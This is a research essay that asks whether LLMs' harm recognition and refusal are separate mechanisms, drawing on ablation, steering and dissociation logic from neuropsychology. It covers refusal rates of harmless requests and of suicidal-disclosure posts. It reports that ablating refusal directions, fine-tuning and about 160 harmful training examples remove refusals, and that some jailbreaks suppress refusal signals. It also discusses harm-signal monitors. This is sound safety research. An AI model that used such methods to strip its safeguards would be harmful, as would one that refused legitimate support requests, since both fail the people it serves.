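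The reason is that activations at this token vary along few dimensions. A standard estimate of their effective number is the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance along one principal axis of the activations. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 10² / 82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one axis. In OLMo-3 the ratio was 14.7 at the template token and 62.8 at the last token of the text before it. A measure that works at the end of a request may therefore fail at the end of the template, so researchers should test it at both positions on a property they know is present.

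### Requests that separate harm from refusal

Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a difference of means mixes harm with refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two without damaging the model by including requests it had handled wrongly. This gave them four groups: harmful requests the model refused, harmless requests it accepted, harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. All were plain requests with no special prompting.

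Zhao and colleagues used the first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, as reference clusters. They then measured which cluster was closer to the activations for the other two groups, both at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template.

| Requests | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
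| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request clustered by harmfulness, whatever the model went on to do, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether it refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens in between and a few earlier ones in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. The last token of the request was the only position where both mismatched groups, harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused, clustered by harmfulness in every model.

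They raise the objection that activations at the second position may also reflect harmfulness, but as the model judges it. If so, the model would accept some harmful requests because it had misjudged them, and the clusters would look the same. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so they went on to test steering.

A different objection to the first position is that accepted and refused harmful requests may share phrasing, which Wang and colleagues showed is easily mistaken for harm. Phrasing does not explain the refused harmless requests as well. Models often refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles that of a harmful one, yet these requests fell on the harmless side.

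Researchers can also use the clusters to score a single request for harmfulness at the first position and for refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Refusal scores were low for all types of jailbreak, but harmfulness scores stayed high for some. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) likewise found in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that some role-play prompts weaken the refusal-related signal just before the reply while the harm signal at the request stays strong.

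Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a detector. On jailbreaks that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. An outside monitor could therefore use the signal to catch harmful requests that the model had not refused. *HARC* (2026) tries to close this gap between recognizing harm and refusing by training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

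A single harmfulness direction may not cover every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a forum study that followed OLMo-3 through training, also reports that types of harm do not converge on one direction. Ablating an average harmfulness direction could therefore leave a model able to recognize some harms, and a probe along that direction could miss those harms.

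### After training a model to accept harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, by training the finished models further on new examples. This had minimal effect on the internal signal of harmfulness. The result resembles a single dissociation, in which refusal is lost and recognition is spared. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the damage is much less local than with ablation. And although the signal could still be read from the fine-tuned models, this does not show that they still used it for anything.

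On their project page, Zhao and colleagues write that fine-tuning had minimal impact on the model's "underlying beliefs about harmfulness and refusal". If the refusal signal also survived in models that had stopped refusing, it no longer matched their behavior. The experiment would then separate both internal signals from behavior, rather than harm recognition from refusal.

### The reply-inversion test

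Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so ordinary refusals can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows that directions at right angles can still fail to be independent when a researcher intervenes on them, so the low cosine isn't enough to show that the two are separate.

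The cosine also depends on how researchers build the directions. In GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions came from the last token of the request and used overlapping sets of examples, the cosine was 0.98.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply-inversion task, a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects.

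1. The prompt describes a request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without steering, the model answers "No" for a request about making a cake and "Certainly" for one about making a bomb. This inverts the usual pattern, in which harmful requests get words of refusal and harmless ones get words of acceptance.
3. Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly".
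4. Steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the answer about the cake at "No".

They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request, whereas the refusal direction triggers refusal without changing the judgment.

The conclusion about the harmfulness direction is well supported. If the direction only made refusal words more likely, the answer should have stayed "No". It also doesn't just make "Certainly" more likely, because it causes refusals in ordinary use. A change in judgment explains both effects, because a model that judges a request harmful will refuse it and will also say that it could cause harm.

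The conclusion about the refusal direction does not follow, because "No" is a word of refusal and the refusal direction may make the model more likely to say it. Steering could have made the cake request seem more harmful, which favors "Certainly", while also making the word "No" more likely. If the second effect was stronger, the model would still answer "No" even though its judgment had changed.

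Another example from Zhao and colleagues suggests that steering does affect the word itself. When they steered the model along the refusal direction on the bomb request, its answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". If that answer reflected the model's judgment, a direction that causes refusals would have made the bomb seem harmless. More plausibly, the direction made "No" more likely whatever the model's judgment was, and Zhao and colleagues themselves say that it directly triggers words of refusal. If so, the unchanged "No" about the cake is weak evidence of the model's judgment.

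A reader commenting on Zhao and colleagues' forum post about the paper asked whether the "refusal rate" plotted for this test was just the share of "No" answers, and argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined it. Jiachen Zhao, the paper's first author, confirmed that it was the share of "No" answers. Zhao added that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that its effect may be "more shallow by directly eliciting refusal tokens from the model".

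The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao predicted mixed results: the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No". Removing the instruction would therefore not solve the original problem, since an answer like "No" would still have two possible causes.

### Rewording the question

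A better control would be to ask the opposite question as well: "Is this request safe to answer? Answer 'Certainly' if it is, otherwise 'No'." Because "No" now means harmful, a shift in judgment toward harm would favor "Certainly" in the original question and "No" in the reworded one, whereas a direct push toward the word "No" would favor "No" in both.

The two answers alone may not be enough to tell these effects apart, so the researcher should also record how likely each answer was. The score is the log-odds of "Certainly" against "No", so it is positive when the model favors "Certainly" and negative when it favors "No". The invented numbers below are for a harmless request.

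| Condition | Original question ("No" means harmless) | Reworded question ("No" means harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −3 | +3 |
| Steering pushes toward "No" by 5 and leaves the judgment alone | −8 | −2 |
| Steering pushes toward "No" by 5 and shifts the judgment toward harm by 4 | −4 | −6 |

With steering, the model answers "No" to both questions in either case, but the changes in the scores differ. If J is the effect of the changed judgment and W is the push toward the word "No", then

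change on the original question = J − W

change on the reworded question = −J − W

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives J. In the middle row, both scores fall by 5, so J = (−5 + 5) / 2 = 0. In the last row, they fall by 1 and 9, so J = (−1 + 9) / 2 = 4. This assumes that the two effects add together and are equally strong in both questions. A researcher could check this assumption by trying several wordings.

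Researchers could also have the model answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, and swap the labels in half the trials. The refusal direction would probably not push the model toward either letter. It might still make the model decline to answer, so researchers would need to report refusals separately.

### The 2026 repetition

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness half of the test in two open models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B.

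The Llama effect disappeared under a stricter control. A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's answers, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with the harmfulness direction and a random direction at the same strength. The harmfulness direction flipped none of Llama's replies and, if anything, moved them slightly toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on Qwen. Even in Qwen, two-thirds of the replies did not flip, so the direction had a real but limited influence on the model's stated judgment.

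This repetition gives some support to the part of the original inference that was already stronger. Reblitz-Richardson reports no steering along the refusal direction in this test, so it is still unclear whether that direction changes a model's judgment of harm or only its choice of words.

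## What to expect if refusal depends on recognition

On the simplest account of safety training, a model first recognizes that a request is harmful and then refuses for that reason. The two abilities would be separate, but ablations could not produce the textbook double dissociation, in which each ability can be lost while the other survives. Ablating refusal would leave recognition intact, but ablating recognition would also remove the model's reason to refuse, so the model would start answering harmful requests. This account therefore predicts only a single dissociation, in which the model stops refusing harmful requests but still recognizes them as harmful.

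The leading theory of memory in the 1960s led to the same kind of prediction. The patient KF contradicted it, because he had lost the supposedly earlier stage but kept the later one. A model that had lost recognition but still refused harmful requests would likewise contradict the two-stage account. Its refusals would have to come from another input, such as a circuit that responds to violent words regardless of what the request means.

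Refusal has inputs other than harm recognition when the request is not harmful. When Khindkar and Povarova removed Gemma's harmful-request features, the model still refused questions about itself. The two-stage account therefore makes sense only as a claim about refusals of harmful requests.

### Predictions of four architectures

The table below compares four ways a model could be organized. A harm report is the model's answer when asked whether a request is harmful, and a refusal means refusing a harmful request. The predictions assume that damage disables a component completely.

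| Architecture | Can reports fail while refusals survive? | Can refusals fail while reports survive? | Can damage to one component remove both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | No | No | Yes |
| Two stages in series: recognition, then refusal | No | Yes | Yes, damage to recognition |
| Two parallel routes, each with its own detection of harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| One shared recognition stage with separate outputs for reporting and refusing | Yes | Yes | Yes, damage to recognition |

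The last architecture yields a double dissociation between reports and refusals, even though both depend on the same recognition. Suppose two people see smoke in a building. One has lost their voice and leaves without shouting a warning, while the other has a broken leg and shouts but can't leave. Shouting and leaving dissociate in both directions, but that doesn't mean people have a separate way of seeing smoke for each.

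This architecture is also more realistic than the plain two-stage one. A model needs some machinery to turn a recognized harm into the word "yes", and an ablation can damage that machinery while leaving recognition intact. So a double dissociation between reports and refusals is possible even if every refusal of a harmful request depends on recognition.

*Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) discusses an experiment on touch that has the same problem. People felt patterns of raised dots and judged either how rough they were or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic stimulation of the brain's touch area made roughness judgments 21% less sensitive and distance judgments 5% less sensitive. Stimulation of the visual area made roughness judgments 2% less sensitive and distance judgments 16% less sensitive. The 5% and 2% effects were too small to distinguish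 from zero, so this is a double dissociation. But both tasks require people to move their fingers, form an impression of the surface, pick out one feature and turn it into a number. The result does not show which of these steps the tasks share.

Only the last column of the table distinguishes parallel routes from a shared recognition stage. To use it, researchers need an ablation at one point that removes both reports and refusals. They also need to check that the model can still translate or summarize the same requests. Otherwise, the ablation may have stopped the model from understanding them, which would remove both in any architecture.

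### Changing one process at a time

Sternberg proposes separate modifiability as the test for separate modules: two processes, A and B, are separate if each can change without the other. To show this, researchers look for one experimental factor that changes A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. Sternberg calls this a double dissociation of subprocesses, as opposed to one of tasks. Sternberg argues that comparing tasks is the wrong way to divide a process into parts, because it requires researchers to assume which parts each task uses and doesn't test that assumption.

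The criterion works for stages that run one after another. In one of Sternberg's examples, people saw a digit that told them which hand to respond with. The experimenters varied how legible the digit was and whether the response took one keystroke or three. They also recorded when the motor cortex became more active on one side, and used that moment to divide each response time into two intervals. A less legible digit lengthened the first interval by 34 milliseconds and the second by 1. A more complex response lengthened the second by 21 and the first by 4. Destroying the first process would have prevented any correct response, but slowing it left the second almost unchanged.

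For harm recognition and refusal, the difficulty is finding a measure of the second process alone. The refusal rate will not do, because it also falls when recognition gets worse. Sternberg calls such a measure composite. A better choice is the relation between how harmful a request looks to the model and how likely the model is to refuse it:

probability of refusal = f(h)

Here h is the request's score along a harmfulness direction, and f describes how the model converts that score into refusal. A factor that affects only recognition changes h without changing f, while a factor that affects only refusal does the reverse.

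Suppose a model refuses every request that scores above 4, and a request scores 6. If someone rewords it to score 3, the model answers, although its threshold is still 4. If an instruction instead raises the threshold to 7, the model also answers, although the request still scores 6. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so finding out which process changed requires measuring the score and the threshold.

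*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) measures such thresholds in eight models, both in ordinary conversation and when the model acts through software tools. It defines the threshold as the harm score at which the model refuses half the time. Across the models, the threshold was higher with tools, so a request had to look more harmful before the model refused it. But the tool setting also shifted the harm scores themselves, so the result is not a good example of factor G and does not show that recognition and refusal can be modified separately.

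A claim that a factor left one process unchanged needs as much evidence as a claim that it changed the other. Sternberg warns that an effect may be statistically insignificant only because the experiment was small or noisy. In one example, an effect that should have been zero was measured at 2.5 milliseconds, but with only six participants the true value could have been as large as 15 milliseconds. Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect has to be to count as none, then show that the true effect is probably smaller than that.

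Another objection is that recognition and refusal may not be distinct stages. In *Methods for modular modelling*, Coltheart points out that many popular models of cognition have modules but no stages, because one module starts passing on information before it has finished processing. The same could be true of a language model if its harm signal builds up over many layers while later components are already using it. This is a problem for methods that infer stages from total response times. It is less of a problem for separate modifiability when each process has its own measure, and Sternberg also applies that criterion to processes that run in parallel.

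### Triggering refusal without recognition

A more direct test is to disable recognition and then give the model some other reason to refuse. If refusal is a later stage that has merely lost its input, it should work again when it gets a different one. The test has four steps:

1. Ablate the harm signal, and confirm that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using questions in which "yes" and "no" each mean harmful half the time.
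2. Check how many of the harmful requests it used to refuse it now answers.
3. Tell the model to decline all questions about cooking, then ask it for a bread recipe.
4. In a fresh copy, ablate the refusal mechanism instead. Check whether the model still recognizes harm, and whether it still declines to give the recipe.

If recognition and refusal are two stages in series, the model in step 3 should still refuse the cooking question even though it no longer recognizes harm. The copy in step 4 should recognize harm but answer both the harmful requests and the cooking question. This would again be a double dissociation, because the cooking question can trigger refusal without going through harm recognition.

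If the model in step 3 gives the recipe, the first ablation must have also damaged refusal, either because the two abilities share a mechanism or because the ablation was too broad. If the copy in step 4 still declines the cooking question, the model probably has a separate mechanism for refusing when instructed to, and step 3 provides little evidence about the mechanism for refusing harmful requests.

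### Whether refusal falls when the harm signal goes

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, ran something close to the second step. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, they found the direction that best separated harmful from safe prompts. They then ablated it at a single layer and tested the models on 200 jailbreak prompts that they normally refuse. Llama Guard 3 classified the replies.

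| Layer of the ablation | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Early (layer 4) | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Middle, where the harm score rises fastest (usually layers 14 to 18) | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Late (layer 30) | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Ablation in the middle layers made each model answer about a third of the prompts it would otherwise have refused. This result would be expected if refusal depends on a harm signal that forms around those layers. It is also consistent with recognition and refusal being a single mechanism, because the experiment did not measure recognition after the ablation.

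The direction may represent refusal as well as harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt took it from the last token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by whether the model will refuse. Mohammad and Bayazıt also do not report ablating a random direction at the same layer, although the weak effects at layers 4 and 30 suggest that not every disturbance has such a large effect.

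The refusals that remained, around 60%, are hard to interpret. They could come from an input other than harm, which would count against a strict two-stage account. But the ablation affected only one layer, so later layers may have rebuilt the harm signal from what was left. A test of recognition at the output would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Other studies report that refusal depends on a harm signal. Reblitz-Richardson found a causal dependence in OLMo but only a correlation in GPT-OSS. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases in harm recognition produced no refusal when the components that encode refusal were absent, which is the expected result if recognition and refusal are successive stages.

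### Shared recognition and uneven refusal across languages

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in another language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines this gap in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in six languages. At layer 11 of 19, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another. The model evidently represents harm in much the same way in all six languages.

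Language does not quite meet Sternberg's condition of changing refusal while leaving recognition alone, because the harm signal was stronger in English. The gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests was 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the other languages, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Some of the uneven refusal could come from weaker recognition.

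Steering gives better evidence that recognition contributes to refusal in this model. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (confidence interval 50% to 78%). Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of them. The harmfulness direction made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

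A threshold would explain why the same push affected harmful requests so much more than harmless ones. The harmful requests that the model had answered may have scored just below the threshold, so a small increase was enough to cross it, while harmless requests scored too far below it. A direction that triggered refusal regardless of the request should have affected both groups more equally.

The difference in activations between refused and answered requests was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10, and was largest in the last layers. A near-zero cosine does not rule out that the harm signal causes refusal, because the layers in between can convert one signal into the other.

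This conversion also took more than one pass through the model. Adding the direction in a single pass made refusal words more likely for about two layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. The model refused only when the direction was added repeatedly as it generated text. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so recognition may affect refusal partly through what the model has already written.

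Halving the output of attention in the final layer also restored refusals for 54% of the harmful requests the model had answered, and caused one refusal among 35 harmless requests. This change can't alter the harm signal at the request, because the model computes that signal in earlier layers. One half of separate modifiability is therefore easy to satisfy in a layered network, because an intervention in a late enough layer can change refusal without changing an earlier measure of recognition. The other half is harder to satisfy. Researchers need to change the harm signal and show that the model still converts a given amount of it into refusal as before, which the Sarvam experiments did not test.

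### From detection to refusal

If recognition and refusal are successive stages, something must connect them. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls this connection routing, the learned process that determines what a model does with content it has detected. The study examines political censorship in models from several laboratories, most of them Chinese. It does not test harmful requests, but the two cases are similar because a censored model also detects a topic and declines to discuss it.

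Probes separated politically sensitive questions from matched controls perfectly in all nine models. This meant little, because probes also reached 100% when separating food prompts from technology prompts, and even when trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of coordinates, a classifier can separate any two groups. A harder test was to train the probe on some political topics and test it on another. Accuracy then ranged from 93.8% to 100% in eight models, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels were right only about half the time on new prompts.

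Another model, Yi-1.5-9B, detected political content but refused no political questions in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank concludes that training had never connected detection to a refusal policy. The case resembles a single dissociation, but without any damage to the model. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data.

Ablating the political direction stopped Qwen3-8B from refusing, but 39% of the model's replies then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square. The direction apparently carried some of the model's knowledge of the topic as well. In three other models, the ablation produced no such substitutions. An ablation can therefore affect only refusal in one model and also disrupt knowledge in another, and a loss of refusal alone does not show which has happened.

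A second study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looks for the components that do the routing in both political censorship and refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, a signal of sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16. An attention head at layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, then appears to cause later heads, called amplifiers, to strengthen the tendency to refuse. The gate attends to the sensitive words themselves, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position.

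To test the order of events, Frank disabled the gate and measured how much each later head still contributed to refusal. The contribution fell in five of six later heads in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. This is evidence that the heads act in sequence, with later ones depending on the gate. But the gate is a small part of that sequence. Swapping its activation between a sensitive prompt and a matched control closed only 1.1% of the measured gap between the two prompts in Qwen, 3.4% in Phi and 8.4% in Gemma.

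In Phi-4-mini, human raters then judged whether the model still refused harmful requests after larger interventions.

| Heads disabled | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |

The large drop in the last row shows that refusal in Phi depends on heads spread over several layers. The gate could still matter, because the confidence interval for the gate alone includes a drop of 15 percentage points. This is the kind of null result Sternberg warns about. A similar intervention in Gemma reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count, even though Gemma's later heads had depended on the gate.

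The raters scored only refusal, so the experiment does not show whether Phi still recognized the requests as harmful after losing the ten heads. If Phi still recognized them, the result would be the single dissociation expected if recognition and refusal are two stages. A simple test would be to ask the altered model whether the same requests are harmful.

### Refusals of suicidal disclosures

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) measured both refusal and a form of recognition after an ablation. It examines models' replies to social media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. Models sometimes refuse to engage with such posts, although most of the posts ask for support rather than for help with anything harmful.

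The researchers found a refusal direction using general harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide. They then ablated it in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-5 nano to judge whether each reply refused to engage and whether it named the risk of suicide or self-harm. The figures below are for a sample of Reddit posts that included every post the model had originally refused.

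| Intervention | Phi: refused | Phi: named the risk | Llama: refused | Llama: named the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 49.8% | 34.0% | 73.7% |
| Ablate the refusal direction | 18.6% | 38.4% | 0.3% | 52.6% |
| Ablate a random direction | 31.4% | 51.9% | 30.9% | 74.5% |
| Subtract a fixed amount along the refusal direction at one layer | 15.2% | 50.0% | 14.9% | 61.6% |

Ablating the refusal direction made both models less likely to name the risk on each of three sets of posts. This does not fit a clean separation in which removing refusal leaves recognition intact. However, a model may recognize a risk without mentioning it in its reply. Refusals often mention suicide when they direct someone to a crisis line, so replies that no longer refuse may also lose those mentions.

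The intervention in the last row of the table subtracted the average change along the refusal direction when the model received a response protocol written by clinicians. In Phi, this reduced refusals slightly more than the full ablation did, but left the naming of risk unchanged. A model can therefore refuse less without naming risk less. The full ablation, which acted on every layer, may have damaged something else as well.

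Phi's other results support this selective effect less strongly. On the smallest set, of 138 posts, naming fell from 33.3% to 24.6%. The drop was not statistically significant but could still be real. In Llama, naming fell on the Reddit posts too, and subtracting a random direction of the same size reduced refusals by a similar amount.

Goel and colleagues also gave the models labels identifying suicidal themes in the Reddit posts. With the labels, Phi's explicit refusals fell from 9.2% to 1.9%, and Llama's refusals of any kind fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. If refusal increased with recognition of danger, the labels should have raised it. One explanation is that the models had been mistaking distress for harmful requests, and the labels helped correct this. The first stage would then have to recognize that a request calls for harmful help, which is different from recognizing that a situation is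 dangerous. An experiment that treats these two kinds of recognition as the same could find that recognition lowers refusal.

### Training the link

Training can also change the connection between recognition and refusal. *HARC* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. In the original Llama, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. The training targeted layers 25 to 28. It made the directions more alike in those layers and later ones, while their similarity changed little in earlier layers. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests also fell on one of two tests in Llama and on both in Qwen.

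This suggests that the link between recognition and refusal is learned and adjustable. It is also easy to undo, since further training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break the protection. A model's architecture evidently does not fix the link's strength, so two copies of one model could give different results after different training.

Whether *HARC* made refusal depend more on recognition is less clear. For a harmful prompt, the part of the training objective that couples the directions is

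loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref measure how strongly the prompt activates each direction, and m is a target value. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Training can reduce the loss by raising p_ref, whether or not the refusal signal is computed from the harm signal. Two parallel routes that both responded to harmful prompts would reduce it equally well.

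The same study found that recognition can come too late to prevent a harmful reply. In one type of jailbreak, the harmfulness score was low at the request but rose while the model was writing its answer. A researcher who measured recognition only during the reply would find that the model recognized harm and did not refuse, and might conclude that recognition no longer led to refusal. But the model may not yet have recognized the harm when it began to comply.

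Ablating the harm signal at the request could show what the training changed. If training made refusal depend more on recognition, the ablation should reduce refusals more in the trained model than in the original. If training built a second route to refusal, the trained model should keep more of its refusals than the original does.

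## Whether one ability simply needs a stronger signal than the other

A model with only one mechanism can also show the single dissociation that the two-stage account predicts, if it needs a stronger harm signal to refuse a request than to judge it harmful. Weakening the signal would stop the refusals first, and the model's continued ability to judge requests harmful could be mistaken for evidence of a separate mechanism. This would be a resource artifact in Shallice's sense, with the strength of the harm signal as the shared resource.

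### One signal, two curves

Shallice analyzed resource artifacts with performance–resource curves, which plot how well a system performs a task against how much of a resource it has. Davies's two conditions for this kind of resource are that damage reduces it and that performance never improves as it falls. A curve can therefore be steep, gradual or flat, but it can't slope downward as the resource increases. Two tasks can draw on the same resource and still have very different curves.

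Let s be the strength of a model's harm signal, from 1 in the undamaged model to 0 when an ablation has removed the signal completely. Suppose two abilities depend on s and nothing else:

judgment accuracy = min(1, 0.5 + s)

refusal rate = max(0, 2s − 1)

At s = 0 the model guesses, so it judges half of the requests correctly. It refuses harmful requests only when s is above 0.5.

| Signal strength s | Judgment accuracy | Refusal rate |
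|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |

Halving the signal from 1 to 0.5 eliminates refusal and leaves judgment perfect. A researcher who tested only these two strengths would find a clear single dissociation, even though the model has one mechanism by construction. Stronger damage would lower judgment too, but that alone wouldn't show that there is only one mechanism, because a stronger ablation might also have damaged a second one.

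### Why the comparison has to run across cases

A model like this can never lose judgment and keep refusal. The proof works for any two abilities, A and B, that depend on one resource and never get worse as it increases. If case 1 does better on A than case 2, it must have more of the resource, so it can't do worse on B.

1. If case 1 had no more of the resource than case 2, it could not do better on A. So case 1 has more of the resource.
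2. More of the resource never makes B worse. So case 1 does at least as well as case 2 on B.

If case 2 nevertheless does better on B, a single resource of this kind can't explain the results, whatever the shapes of the curves.

The proof compares two cases on the same task. Comparing two tasks within each case is not enough, because the tasks' curves may cross. In the invented results below, both abilities are scored from 0 to 1, and a judgment score of 0 means the model is guessing.

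| Damage | Judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A single resource can explain both cases because the first, which is mildly damaged, does better on both tasks, even though it seems to have lost mainly refusal and the second mainly judgment. Suppose mild damage leaves 0.6 of the resource and severe damage leaves 0.4. Refusal might equal the amount left, while judgment stays high down to 0.6 and then drops steeply. This is why Shallice required each case to do better than the other on one of the tasks, and the same requirement applies to a pair of ablations.

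Even a crossover across cases rules out only a single resource. Davies describes a system in which both tasks need both of two modules, but each task is more demanding of a different one. For example, let m₁ and m₂ be the working fractions of the two modules:

judgment = min(1, m₁, 2m₂)

refusal = min(1, 2m₁, m₂)

Halving m₁ lowers judgment to 0.5 and leaves refusal at 1, while halving m₂ does the reverse. This is a proper double dissociation, yet removing either module completely would abolish both abilities. Partial damage can therefore make two abilities look more separate than they are. Removing each module completely would reveal the overlap, if researchers can find the whole module and remove nothing else.

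### When damage raises a score

The proof also holds only if damage never improves performance. Ablation can violate this condition, as when Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3's refusal direction at a single layer and the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Suppose a model refuses whenever it can't clearly classify a request as harmful or harmless. Weakening its harm signal would then lower its score on judging harm and raise its score on refusal, so the scores would cross over even though both abilities depend on the same signal.

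Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter pattern that covers such cases, called a reversed association. In the definition that Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, give, it combines two findings. Between one pair of conditions, the two scores change in the same direction. Between another pair, they change in opposite directions. Three conditions are enough, as in this invented example:

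| Condition | Judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ablation X | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ablation Y | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ablation X lowers both scores, while ablation Y lowers judgment and raises refusal. A single resource that increases both abilities can't produce Y's result, and one that increases judgment but decreases refusal can't produce X's. So no single resource can explain all three rows, as long as each ability always changes in one direction as the resource grows. When researchers have good reason to think that both abilities can only increase with the resource, the ordinary crossover is enough to rule out a single resource.

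Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, recommend a graphical version called state-trace analysis, which plots each condition as a point, with one ability on each axis. According to *State-trace analysis*, a study of an artificial neural network, points that lie on a single curve count as evidence for one process, and points that do not fit a single curve count as evidence for more than one. In the example with signal strength s, every ablation has to land on the same L-shaped path. Refusal falls from 100% to zero while judgment stays perfect, and then judgment falls. An ablation that left refusal at 100% and judgment at 75% would be off the path.

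The remaining assumption, that each ability keeps changing in one direction, does not always hold for language models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering two Qwen3 models toward refusal first increased their refusals of unsafe requests. Refusal peaked at a steering strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, then collapsed to near zero, probably because very strong steering disrupts the model's processing in general. If judgment worsened steadily over the same range, refusal and judgment would first move in opposite directions and then fall together, so strengthening a single intervention would produce a reversed association.

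*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found simpler behavior in three vision-language models, where refusal usually changed smoothly and in one direction with steering strength. Researchers can't assume either behavior, so they need to measure how refusal varies with steering strength in the model they are testing, leaving out strengths at which its replies become incoherent.

A reversed association also does not prove that the processes behind it are functionally independent, meaning that the level of one does not determine the level of the other. Dunn and Kirsner held that it does, but Kadlec and van Rooij disprove this with a counterexample. Let the score on one task be p + q, so that it rises with each of two processes, and let p determine q by the rule q = −p². The score is then p − p². If the score on the second task is p, the two scores rise together until p reaches 0.5, after which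 the first falls while the second keeps rising.

Something similar could happen in a model if a stronger harm signal favored refusal directly but also drove a second process, such as offering a safe alternative instead. Refusal could then rise and later fall as the harm signal grew, even though that signal controlled both processes. The two processes would be distinct, but the second could not vary without the first. Two varying quantities can also belong to one mechanism, since a single detector has both a signal strength and a threshold, and different ablations could change each.

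### Ceilings and thresholds

Judgment in the first worked example looked intact at s = 0.5 because it was at its ceiling, and probe accuracy can hide damage in the same way. Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves with centers 12 standard deviations apart. If an ablation halves the distance to 6, a cutoff midway between the centers still classifies 99.87% of requests correctly, and the probe would have an 87% chance of a perfect score on 100 test requests. An accuracy of 100% before and after an ablation therefore can't show that the ablation left recognition intact. In Reblitz-Richardson's ablation of Llama, the accuracy of a probe for moral content stayed at 100% while the model's moral judgments became less accurate.

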